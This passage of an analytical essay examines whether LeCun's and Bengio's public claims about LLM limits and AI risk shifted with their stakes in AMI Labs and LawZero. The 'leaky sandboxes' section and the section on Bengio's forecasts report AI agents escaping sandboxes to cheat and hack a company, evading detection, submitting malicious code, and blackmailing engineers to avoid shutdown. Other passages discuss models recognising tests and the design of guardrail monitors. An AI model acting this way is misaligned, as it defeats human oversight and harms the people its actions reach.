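LeCun helped to promote Llama. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report on his appearance at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, describes weekly debates among Meta's leaders about whether to release Llama 2 openly. LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release. This fits his view that LLMs are useful and safe to publish, but it also suggests that he did not oppose his employer's main AI product.

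By LeCun's own account, SiliconANGLE overstated his role when it credited him with overseeing Llama's development. On 27 November 2025 he posted that he had not worked directly on any Llama model, Blockchain News reported. About a dozen researchers at FAIR in Paris had built the first one, and the generative AI unit had built the rest. LeCun had reason to distance himself from Llama, since the latest version had flopped and he had announced his departure, but many people at Meta could have contradicted him if his account were false.

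That flop was Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Outside testers could not reproduce the advertised benchmark scores, and some suspected that Meta had tested different models from the ones it released. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, denied this and blamed differences in how cloud services ran the models, according to the news aggregator Briefly. LeCun told Heikkilä that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

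Suppose one version of a model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in programming, while another scores 60 and 80. A table that reports the better score for each subject shows 80 for both. But each version averages 70, and nobody can download a model that does well in both subjects.

LeCun said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. In June Zuckerberg made the deal with Scale AI and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Under the reorganisation, LeCun reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025).

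In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, as chief scientist of the new labs. LeCun responded that his role and FAIR's mission were "unchanged", according to Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*. By September he was considering resigning, partly because of Zhao's appointment, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. So his public remarks about Meta's internal affairs were probably more diplomatic than his private opinion.

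The publication rules in that headline required stricter internal review of FAIR's work before release. They must have been especially galling to LeCun, who had joined the company in 2013 on three conditions: he would keep his NYU job, he would not move to California, and the lab would publish its results.

LeCun had many reasons to leave. He had lost influence, started reporting to a much younger manager and seen Meta close FAIR's robotics group. He also told Heikkilä that world models had uses in jet engines and heavy industry that didn't interest Meta. A researcher who expected LLMs to succeed might have left for half of these reasons, so his departure is only moderate evidence that he acted on his view of LLMs.

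### Dissent at Meta and what it cost

In the Financial Times interview, LeCun said he was sure many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would like him not to tell the world that LLMs are a dead end for superintelligence. He said he wasn't going to change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong", and that his integrity as a scientist would not allow it. He described the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence effort as "completely LLM-pilled" and said staying had become politically difficult.

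This is weaker evidence of pressure than it first appears. LeCun was guessing at what his colleagues wanted, and he described no order, request or threat. When Heikkilä pointed out that he now had a young boss, LeCun answered that Wang wasn't telling him what to do. He also had a reason to present himself as a scientist who defied his employer on principle, because he was raising money at the time and investors find that attractive in a founder.

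His public statements from those months are better evidence, since they don't depend on his memory. On 8 July 2025, a few weeks after Wang's arrival, he explained on stage why he called LLMs a dead end, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that they were useful tools but lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He had already called LLMs "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" in April 2024, according to Winsome Marketing's *Yann LeCun Is Reportedly Leaving Meta to Chase "World Models"*. Meta committed much more heavily to LLMs between those two dates, but he did not soften the claim.

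LeCun probably did not risk his livelihood by saying this, because he had a Turing Award and a university chair. heise's *Confirmed* notes that his blunt words about Silicon Valley added to his reputation, and that Meta benefited from calling him its chief scientist. The same statements from a junior engineer on the Llama team would have been much stronger evidence of independence.

LeCun also had an interest within Meta in criticising LLMs. Zuckerberg and Bosworth backed his world-model project at FAIR, which needed money and computing power that the LLM teams also wanted. His argument that LLMs were a dead end therefore also supported funding for his own side of the company. Until 2025, his criticism of Meta's strategy may not have gone against his own interests.

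That explanation is less convincing for his last year at Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* cites Bloomberg reporting that he was struggling to get money for fundamental research while Meta spent billions on other projects and famous recruits. If he was criticising LLMs to win funding, it wasn't working, and repeating the criticism in public under a new boss who believed in LLMs was a poor way to get it. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, thought a scientist with his views was unlikely to last at a company so desperate to catch up with its competitors.

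### When the company became a plan

By 2025 LeCun's dissent could already have served to promote AMI Labs. That depends on when he began planning the company, which the reports narrow down but don't date exactly.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | LeCun considers leaving Meta, according to insiders |
| September 2025 | He considers resigning, according to The Information |
| By 11 November 2025 | He is in early talks with investors |
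| 18 or 19 November 2025 | He confirms that he will leave and start a company |
| Mid-December 2025 or later | AMI Labs comes into existence |

The Financial Times reported the investor talks, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun reportedly leaving Meta to launch new AI startup* summarises that report. Bloomberg obtained LeCun's memo to staff, which its *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) dates to 19 November, a day later than Fortune does. The last date follows from Bloomberg's description of the company as less than three months old on 10 March 2026.

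LeCun told Heikkilä that the November leak "pushed us to accelerate the calendar", so he and colleagues were already planning before 11 November. The earliest reported sign that he was thinking of leaving is from the middle of the year.

LeCun may have privately considered a start-up before he spoke about one publicly. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that he had promoted the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence" at Meta before it became the name of a company. A research programme with its own name and a famous leader is easy to turn into a start-up, so he had a valuable option to start one well before he decided to do so.

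His statements from July 2025 onwards could therefore reflect an interest in the new company, but those from 2022 and 2024 predate any plan for it that reporters have uncovered.

### The same question, four times

Between 2022 and 2026, LeCun repeatedly addressed whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence. His 2022 answer is in the *Noema* essay. In early 2024 he discussed the question at length with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces much of the transcript. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. After leaving Meta, he spoke to MIT Technology Review, whose Spanish edition published the conversation.

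| Date and employer | Can LLMs reach human level? | What they lack | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Meta | "Never", if trained on language alone | Knowledge that words do not capture | A modular system with a world model, in outline only |
| Early 2024, Meta | No, they are "missing essential components" | Physical understanding, memory, reasoning, planning | JEPA, though nobody knows how to train it to plan at several levels |
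| May 2025, Meta | Not by scaling alone: "just not going to happen" | The same four things, as he said that July | Self-supervised learning from video |
| January 2026, AMI Labs | No, and the belief that scaling will do it is false | A world model, and so real reasoning and planning | JEPA trained on video, audio and sensor data; huge conceptual advances still to come |

The content barely changes. Even the illustrations survived the move. In 2024 he told Fridman that an LLM's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes per second:

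16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On those figures, a small child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the LLM. The post's author found a source that puts the optic nerve's capacity ten times lower, which would reduce the ratio to about six, and added that most of the signal probably isn't useful information. LeCun was still comparing chatbots with four-year-olds in July 2026, when Dina reported his talk at RAISE. The comparison is a shaky argument for "never", because a byte of video may teach much less than a byte of text, but LeCun was already making it while Meta employed him.

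LeCun's certainty is harder to compare, but it did not rise steadily as AMI Labs approached. In 2022 he said "never", which was stronger than his wording in the Fridman interview or in those of May 2025 and January 2026. When Fridman asked whether one could build a world model by predicting words, he answered "most probably no". He gave no such qualification in the two later interviews, so those three alone would suggest growing confidence. Financial Times' *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence* reports another 2024 interview, in which he denied that LLMs could reason "in any reasonable definition of the term".

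LeCun's tone seems to depend more on the setting than on his employer. In the academic conversation he published with Manyika in 2026, he calmly goes through the limitations of LLMs. Brown University (2026) reports that in a talk there that spring, when he had the same stake, he said an industry worth hundreds of billions was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

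One change in LeCun's wording does favour AMI Labs. His position in May 2025 was "not by scaling alone", which leaves room for a human-level system that combines an LLM with memory, search and other parts. In January 2026 he said that human-level systems would not be built on LLMs at all, although he expected LLMs to serve as a kind of orchestrator within larger systems. The later claim gives investors more reason to back a separate company. But he had implied much the same thing in 2024 when he called LLMs an "off-ramp", so he probably moved between the two claims without noticing the difference.

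LeCun's consistency counts strongly against shaping, but it doesn't show that he was following the evidence, because someone can also hold a view steady by ignoring new results. In July 2025 he objected that LLMs spend a fixed amount of computation on each response. By then developers had released reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so spend more computation on harder problems. He would presumably reply that these are no longer pure LLMs, but that keeps his claim consistent partly by applying it to fewer systems.

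### What did change after LeCun left

LeCun became ruder about people who disagree with him. In 2024 he told Fridman that "we're fooled by their fluency", describing a mistake anyone might make. In December 2025, after his departure became public, he said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI, and in June 2026 he told the VivaTech audience that believers in LLMs had taken a pill. The amplification hypothesis predicts that his attacks on rivals would sharpen in this way.

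Leaving Meta could have had the same effect on what LeCun said even without a new stake, because the people there who believed in language models were his colleagues. But if he had only been released from restraint, his harshest criticism should have been of Meta. He did call Wang inexperienced and the later Llama models duds, but he told MIT Technology Review that there was no reason to be upset with Meta and that it could be AMI Labs' first customer. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* reports that, in LeCun's telling, Zuckerberg replied to his resignation with "OK, we can work together". LeCun seems to have been freer to insult other people at Meta than Zuckerberg, who might sign a contract with his company.

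The Llama 4 affair is the clearest case in which LeCun's job affected what he said. In 2025 a Meta vice-president publicly denied that the company had manipulated the tests, and LeCun confirmed the manipulation to the Financial Times as he was leaving. He had no duty to say so earlier, and he may not have known the details at the time. Still, a scientist who is frank about LLMs in general may not be equally frank about his employer's.

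Some of LeCun's new claims also closely match his company's interests. In December 2025, according to Fortune, he said that to pursue this kind of research "you have to go outside the Valley—to Paris", where AMI Labs has its headquarters. He had spent twelve years doing this research for a Silicon Valley company, though he was based in New York and had a laboratory in Paris. French Tech Journal reports that Zuckerberg backed the research. LeCun also told MIT Technology Review that governments and industry wanted a credible AI company that was neither American nor Chinese. That may be true, but it is a sales argument and doesn't bear on whether LLMs can think.

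LeCun's confidence in his own alternative to LLMs grew more than his doubts about them. In 2022 he could offer only principles. In 2024 he told Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to plan at several levels of detail, from leaving the office to catching a plane to Paris. By January 2026 he promised "baby" versions of his new systems within 12 months and larger ones within a few years.

There had been real progress in between, including V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta's researchers described in June 2025. LeCun also allowed that there might be an obstacle "we're not seeing yet", and told MIT Technology Review that human-level AI would not arrive in the next year or two. These caveats suggest that he was not purely promoting his work, but he did make the 12-month forecast while seeking investors. Unlike the claim that LLMs will never reach human level, the forecast has a deadline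 of about the end of 2026.

### Bengio's alarm and Bengio's optimism

Bengio's move is a less decisive test, because founding LawZero increased an interest he already had instead of reversing it. His statements about the danger from agents have also followed a different pattern from his statements about the remedy.

Bengio's view of the danger of AI agents has hardly changed. At Davos in January 2025, before LawZero's launch, he said companies were putting their resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". A year later, in an interview reported by Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he said agents had improved exponentially, as he had expected. He still worried that more autonomous systems would be harder to predict.

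His statements about the remedy show a larger change:

| Date and main affiliation | Remedy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Université de Montréal and Mila | An AI that answers questions and does not act; a ban on powerful autonomous systems unless someone proves them safe | Such a system would not need alignment |
| February 2025, the same | Scientist AI, also used as a guardrail on agents | A safer path, but users could turn it into an agent |
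| January 2026, LawZero | An honest predictor as the foundation for more capable systems | "Very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible |
| July 2026, LawZero | A predictor with a guardrail, and a formal safety case | A small chance of danger, given several assumptions and exclusions |

Bengio told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". He said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He credited a line of thinking rather than one breakthrough, and especially his work since creating LawZero.

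The chronology is slightly odd because Bengio had a possible fix within about four months of the despair he described. Three years before the interview was January 2023, and by 7 May 2023 he had published the basic idea of an AI scientist without goals. His belief that the fix would work rose sharply in 2025.

A founder has an obvious interest in that belief, because an organisation that offers only despair has trouble recruiting staff and raising money. Bengio's optimism also rests on his own laboratory's work and not on anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done, so it makes LawZero look more valuable. Goldman's article appeared on 15 January 2026, the day LawZero announced its board and advisory council, and the Canadian government announced its letter of intent the following month. A founder would probably express such optimism on such a day whichever of the three explanations is correct.

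Yet Bengio had made some technical progress, since the safety case he was presenting by October 2025 is much more specific than the February paper. If he worked out that argument during 2025 and thought it was sound, he had a good reason to become more optimistic, regardless of who employed him.

However, the argument supports only part of the optimism. For Scientist AI to avert a disaster, the design has to work, someone has to build it in time, and the companies with the most powerful systems have to use it or something like it. Suppose, for illustration, that Bengio had put the chances of these at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed. The combined chance would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 4%. If his research raised the first figure to 0.8, the combined chance would rise to about 10%. That is a big margin in relative terms, but Scientist AI would still have about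 a 90% chance of failing to avert a disaster.

Bengio accepts that a technical solution is not enough. He told Goldman that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands, and that he wants the board's help in deciding whom to work with and how to share the results. He also said he was increasingly confident that the work could succeed "in a reasonable number of years", soon enough to matter. This is the forecast a funder would most like to hear, but a theorem about training does not support it, because it depends on money, engineers and how fast other companies move.

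Bengio admitted to Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his view. That he is more optimistic than peers who lack his stake suggests that the stake amplified his optimism. But those peers did not have the same evidence in January 2026, because LawZero published the full safety case only in July. Some of the gap may have come from what Bengio knew and they didn't. If the argument deserved his confidence, other safety researchers should have moved some way towards his view after reading it. The more of them who read it without changing their minds, the more of his optimism has to be attributed to his interest as LawZero's founder.

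## How each man answered unwelcome results in 2026

In 2026, AI systems did things that LeCun had said language models could not do, and some newer models behaved better in safety tests than Bengio's warnings suggested. A motivated reasoner may accept a small experiment that supports his view and dismiss a large one that doesn't, or defend a failed claim by redefining its terms.

A fair test compares what each man predicted beforehand with what happened, and checks whether he admitted any failed predictions. People who learn from evidence often narrow their claims, but it is suspicious when someone presents the narrower claim as what he had said all along.

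### What LeCun said language models could not do

In January 2026 LeCun still denied that scaling LLMs would lead to superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traces this view to the start of the ChatGPT era. The claim has no deadline, so nothing in 2026 could refute it, but he had supported it with more specific claims that could be refuted.

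| Date | LeCun's claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so not even a "GPT-5000" will learn it | False; chatbots were answering correctly by 2023 |
| August 2022 | A model might explain long division without being able to do it | True of models then, not of the best ones now |
| Early 2024 | Errors pile up as an LLM writes, so long answers go wrong | False for systems that check their work |
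| 2024 | LLMs cannot reason by any reasonable definition | Very hard to defend |
| February 2026 | No car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can | Still true |

LeCun gave the argument about errors to the podcaster Lex Fridman in roughly mathematical form. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, whatever came before. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

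(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. LeCun told Fridman that independent errors were a strong assumption. The formula also assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. If a system can check each step and try again, and each try succeeds 90% of the time, ten independent tries at one step will all fail once in ten billion cases. A 10,000-step chain will then fail about once in a million.

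This kind of checking is now routine in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In October OpenAI had released 372 papers of new mathematics by an unreleased model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for them but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them.

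AI also improved at ordinary paid work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for its new model.

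LeCun can reply that a model working with a proof checker is not a "pure" LLM. That makes his claim defensible as worded but leaves it with little practical value. People who heard him say that LLMs can't reason wanted to know what products built on LLMs would be able to do, and he misled them about that.

### Cats, cars and the Riemann hypothesis

On 22 November Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by writing on X that superintelligence had clearly arrived. LeCun replied that he had just learned that we have superintelligence but still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions. According to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026), he added that robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that it was best not to mention cats. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports that he called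 an AI that can't drive "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence).

This was a good reply to Musk, who once expected level-5 Teslas by 2021 and whose newest robotaxi still works only in limited areas and conditions. But it did not address what the proof implies about reasoning.

LeCun used the driving argument at a summit in India in February, nine months before the Riemann result, so he did not invent it to escape that result. According to Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, he granted at the summit that AI could pass the bar exam and excel at mathematical Olympiads. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* quotes him adding that developers have millions of hours of recordings of people driving, so a machine should be able to learn by imitating them, but "that hasn't actually happened". He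 had made the same point about continuous sensory data before, using the examples of surfers in 2022 and the optic nerve in 2024.

In July 2026, LeCun similarly said that robots still fell short of a house cat, and he called the G in AGI "nonsense". The first remark repeats the sensory argument, but the second makes his broader position harder to test, because if no intelligence is general, nobody can show that an LLM has become generally intelligent. He has disliked the term for years, so he didn't come up with this objection to avoid recent results, but he should say which human abilities an LLM would need before he would concede.

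LeCun's clearest retreat came in Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI released its 372 papers. He said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception has a decent basis, since software can check proofs and programs. But he made no such exception in 2024, when he flatly denied that LLMs could reason. In Seoul he stated the exception openly, though as a description of current AI and not as a correction of his earlier view.

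LeCun's claim about the physical world has mostly held up in 2026, but he has narrowed his claim about reasoning to exclude the two fields where it failed most obviously. In Seoul he also said that AI evolves gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. But in mathematics, AI went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in less than a year and a half.

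LeCun also had welcome evidence that autumn. In a study posted on 29 October, he and Randall Balestriero claimed that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). That result can support the view that size isn't everything, but it can't show that the small model would drive a car or tidy a kitchen, which LeCun demanded when the news was about Claude. If today's robots all fall short of a cat, as he says, then his own approach, JEPA, also fails the test he set for LLMs, yet he treats the failure as evidence only against LLMs.

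### The leaky sandboxes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident challenged LeCun's view of AI risk. He told Forlini that agents in such incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

He is right that better containment would have prevented the damage, but weak containment explains only how an agent gets out, not why it tries to. Bengio described the agents in that summer's incidents as escaping in order to cheat on their tasks, trying to avoid detection, and coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified. If that is accurate, they did "exactly what they've been asked to do" only in the sense that they pursued a requested result, using methods that the people who requested it would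 not have approved.

If poor containment is the whole problem, agents in secure sandboxes should rarely attempt to escape, but if training causes the behaviour, they should keep trying and failing. Counting attempts would therefore distinguish the two explanations better than counting escapes. One result already counts somewhat against LeCun's view. In a separate test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

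LeCun's reply is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Russell in 2019, that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a dangerous robot without safeguards. That reassurance depended on developers being competent. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which comes close to conceding that they lack that competence, yet he still had "zero concerns". Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI might cause "great harm to the world".

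No AMI Labs product depends on this view. Constantin describes the company as building world models for industry, and a factory could buy one whether agents escape because of bad training or bad sandboxes. The company is connected to the view in two weaker ways. Bengio's warning also covers the machines that AMI Labs wants to build, so it could worry customers and regulators. LeCun was also in Seoul arguing against calls to slow AI development, and a slowdown could delay a company that has hardly begun. However, he gave much the same reassurance in 2019, when AMI Labs didn't exist and Facebook had no agents to sell. The company therefore can't be the source of his view, though it gives him a reason to keep it.

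### Bengio's forecasts

Bengio wrote in his October 2026 letter that ChatGPT made him realise AI was "much more advanced" than he had assumed (Bengio). He plainly admits a failed forecast, and LeCun has made no equally plain admission about reasoning. But this admission is easy for Bengio to make now because it supports his warning. It would be harder for him to admit that he had been too alarmed.

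When he launched LawZero in June 2025, Bengio said that AI might be able to create "extremely dangerous bioweapons" as early as 2026, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. His forecast was about what AI could do, so the absence of an attack wouldn't refute it. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* listed "real assistance" to someone making a biological weapon among the harms AI can already do. But helping a person make a weapon is much less than creating one, and Bengio didn't specify in his forecast how much help would count.

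A forecast that something could happen as early as 2026 can be honest even though nothing that happens in 2026 could prove it wrong. If Bengio thought the chance was 5%, he was right to warn people, even though nothing would happen 19 times out of 20. But without a probability or an agreed test, such as whether novices with a chatbot do better than novices without one at a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, nobody can tell a sound warning from an exaggerated one. LeCun's promise of "baby" versions of his systems within 12 months is much easier to check.

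Bengio made a more testable claim at the same launch. He said frontier models were already showing self-preservation and deception, and that "this will only accelerate" as they became more capable and agentic. He cited test scenarios as evidence, including one in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. A year later, OpenAI's agents were attacking a real company. LeCun's reassurances would not have led anyone to expect that, and Bengio deserves credit for the warning.

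His October 2025 extrapolation that AI would reach human-level planning within five years also looks reasonable so far. The length of tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every seven months when METR first published the trend in March 2025. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Only some of the evidence on misbehaviour supports his view. In the AI Security Institute's replays, Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked less often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. If "only accelerate" means that each more capable model should behave worse than the last, the prediction is already wrong.

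These results are especially unwelcome at LawZero because a new model that behaves better after ordinary training is slight evidence that companies might fix their agents without Scientist AI.

The good news is open to a serious objection, because the newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested. Bengio's theory of deception would predict that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. But if both good and bad behaviour confirm the theory, tests can no longer count against it. Bengio accepted contrived scenarios as evidence of danger in 2025, when a model might also have guessed that the scenario was a test. He should therefore give some weight to improvement in similar scenarios, and say what further result would reassure him. Good behaviour among models that show no sign of suspecting a test would be a reasonable choice.

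Bengio's wording varies with the audience, and his caveats are in his blog post, which the fewest people will read. In that post, written on 11 September after a summer that seemed to prove him right, he called his explanations "hypotheses" and said that misbehaviour "could keep growing in severity" unless developers changed how they train models. That is weaker than "will only accelerate", and someone trying to exploit the incidents would hardly have weakened it. Five days later, when Canada and Germany announced their grant to LawZero, he said in an interview in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. By 24 November the better test results were out, but his message in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* was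 no milder.

### The standard for Scientist AI

In 2023 Bengio wanted governments to ban powerful autonomous systems unless someone proved them safe. Scientist AI has not met that standard, but it doesn't need to yet, because LawZero has released no such system. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the case for the design consists mainly of arguments, especially the safety case of July 2026, and nobody has measured the key quantities in that safety case.

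Bengio has expressed more confidence than the demonstrations support. In the October letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of reaching AI that people can control, and that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more in funding. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the safety case as backing for an AI that would watch, judge and block the models that organisations already run. A theorem about whether training produces a dangerous Predictor can't show that the resulting guardrail would be any good at that job.

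Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and that a guardrail blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the actions it blocks would be harmful, so a company might well switch it off. Honest probabilities would help people choose a better threshold, but it would take experiments to find out whether the trade-off is tolerable.

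LawZero could run part of that experiment before it has a finished product. It could test an early guardrail on the recorded actions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, mixed with ordinary work, and publish how many attacks it stops and how many harmless actions it blocks. So far Bengio has judged his own system mostly by how it ought to behave, although he judges OpenAI and Anthropic by what their systems do. LeCun shows the same leniency towards JEPA.

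### Conviction, reputation and money

Neither man's leniency shows that money influenced him. Scientists with nothing to sell also defend old theories out of conviction or pride, redefining terms and excusing their own side's weak results. An unannounced retreat from a claim is good evidence that someone is attached to it, but such a retreat is about equally likely whether the attachment comes from a company or from a life's work, so it does little to show which is the source.

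Comparing LeCun with Gary Marcus, who has no stake in AMI Labs, helps a little. Marcus responded to OpenAI's October papers with a similar doubt, writing that the system might be only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no generality outside fields where a computer can check the answer. But in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) also allowed that it "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", and said what he would need to know to decide, including how the system worked and how often it failed. His reply is more useful than LeCun's because evidence could show that his doubt was mistaken.

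Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who works at a French public research institute, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. Eight days later, in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. Jordan had been warning against AI hype since 2019, so a distinguished researcher can reach such a view without owning part of a start-up. However, he has a rival approach to promote, which treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

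Alexandr Wang, LeCun's former boss at Meta, drew the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. He said that superintelligence was arriving and that the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison (Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Wang runs a division that Meta named after superintelligence, and LeCun runs a company that needs investors to want something other than LLMs. Each man's reaction suits his employer, but anyone who knew their opinions in 2025 could have predicted both reactions without knowing where they worked.

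Bengio would also find it painful to back down even if LawZero's funding were permanently guaranteed. He has written that he devoted himself to reducing the risks of AI because he couldn't bear to leave his grandchildren's future to chance, and he has asked researchers he trained to leave their jobs over those risks.

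## What the critics say about their own and each other's motives

It is hard to tell from people's conduct whether money, pride or conviction motivates them, so their own accounts are worth considering. LeCun, Bengio and their opponents have said a good deal about why they believe what they do and why they think others disagree. They know things about their own motives that no financial record shows, but they are usually guessing when they explain a rival's.

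Few of the accusations in this dispute go against the accuser's own interest, and few are easy to check.

### The quarrel of October 2023

LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook early that month, and in VentureBeat's account they discussed only the substance of their disagreement. Bengio compared releasing powerful open models to handing out weapons. LeCun replied that developers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes.

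On 29 October, a few days before a summit on AI safety in Britain, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, challenged LeCun on X. He wrote that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments about extinction, according to DailyAI. LeCun replied in a long post, quoted by Futurism, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted governments to write rules that suited their companies.

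Regulatory capture could work through fixed costs. If a law made every developer pay $5 million for a safety check on each new model, costs would rise by 1% for a company that spends $500 million on training and double for a start-up that spends $5 million. Developers of open models would have a further problem, because they can't recall a model that a regulator later finds unsafe. LeCun wrote that if the "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI", according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023).

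This argument identifies who might gain from strict rules, but it doesn't show that Altman, Hassabis or Amodei warned about extinction to get them. The passages the press quoted contain no memo, witness or draft law. Who gains would also depend on the details of the rules. If the $5 million check applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the start-up would pay nothing and the big companies would pay in full. A lobbyist trying to crush small competitors would be unlikely to ask for that exemption, so the rules each company requested would be better evidence of its motives than its leader's speeches.

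LeCun soon softened the charge. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had gone further, saying that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open source, Business Insider reported. Ng also accused them of lying. LeCun replied that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some of the companies' leaders were "genuinely worried", according to VentureBeat. He thought they exaggerated, and that a superiority complex made them trust themselves, but not the public, with AI. In the same post he praised Meta as one big company that released its models and wasn't lying.

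As Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun would have gained more from letting people think his competitors were liars, so his concession deserves more weight than his original post. The concession also changes the accusation a lot, because a leader who sincerely fears extinction may ask for rules that help his company without having planned it that way.

Ng's theory also fit poorly with Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and with Bengio, who ran no large AI company. LeCun had a different explanation. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. He was accusing them of naivety, which doesn't require Bengio to gain anything.

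Bengio answered publicly on 2 November, telling Business Insider that LeCun was claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows", and that such claims were dangerous without strong evidence. He added that LeCun agreed with him that human-level AI could plausibly take anything from a few years to a few decades. Bengio did not accuse LeCun of serving Meta. He accepted part of LeCun's complaint, calling the concentration of power the "number two problem" after extinction, and advised governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies.

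### Accusations against LeCun

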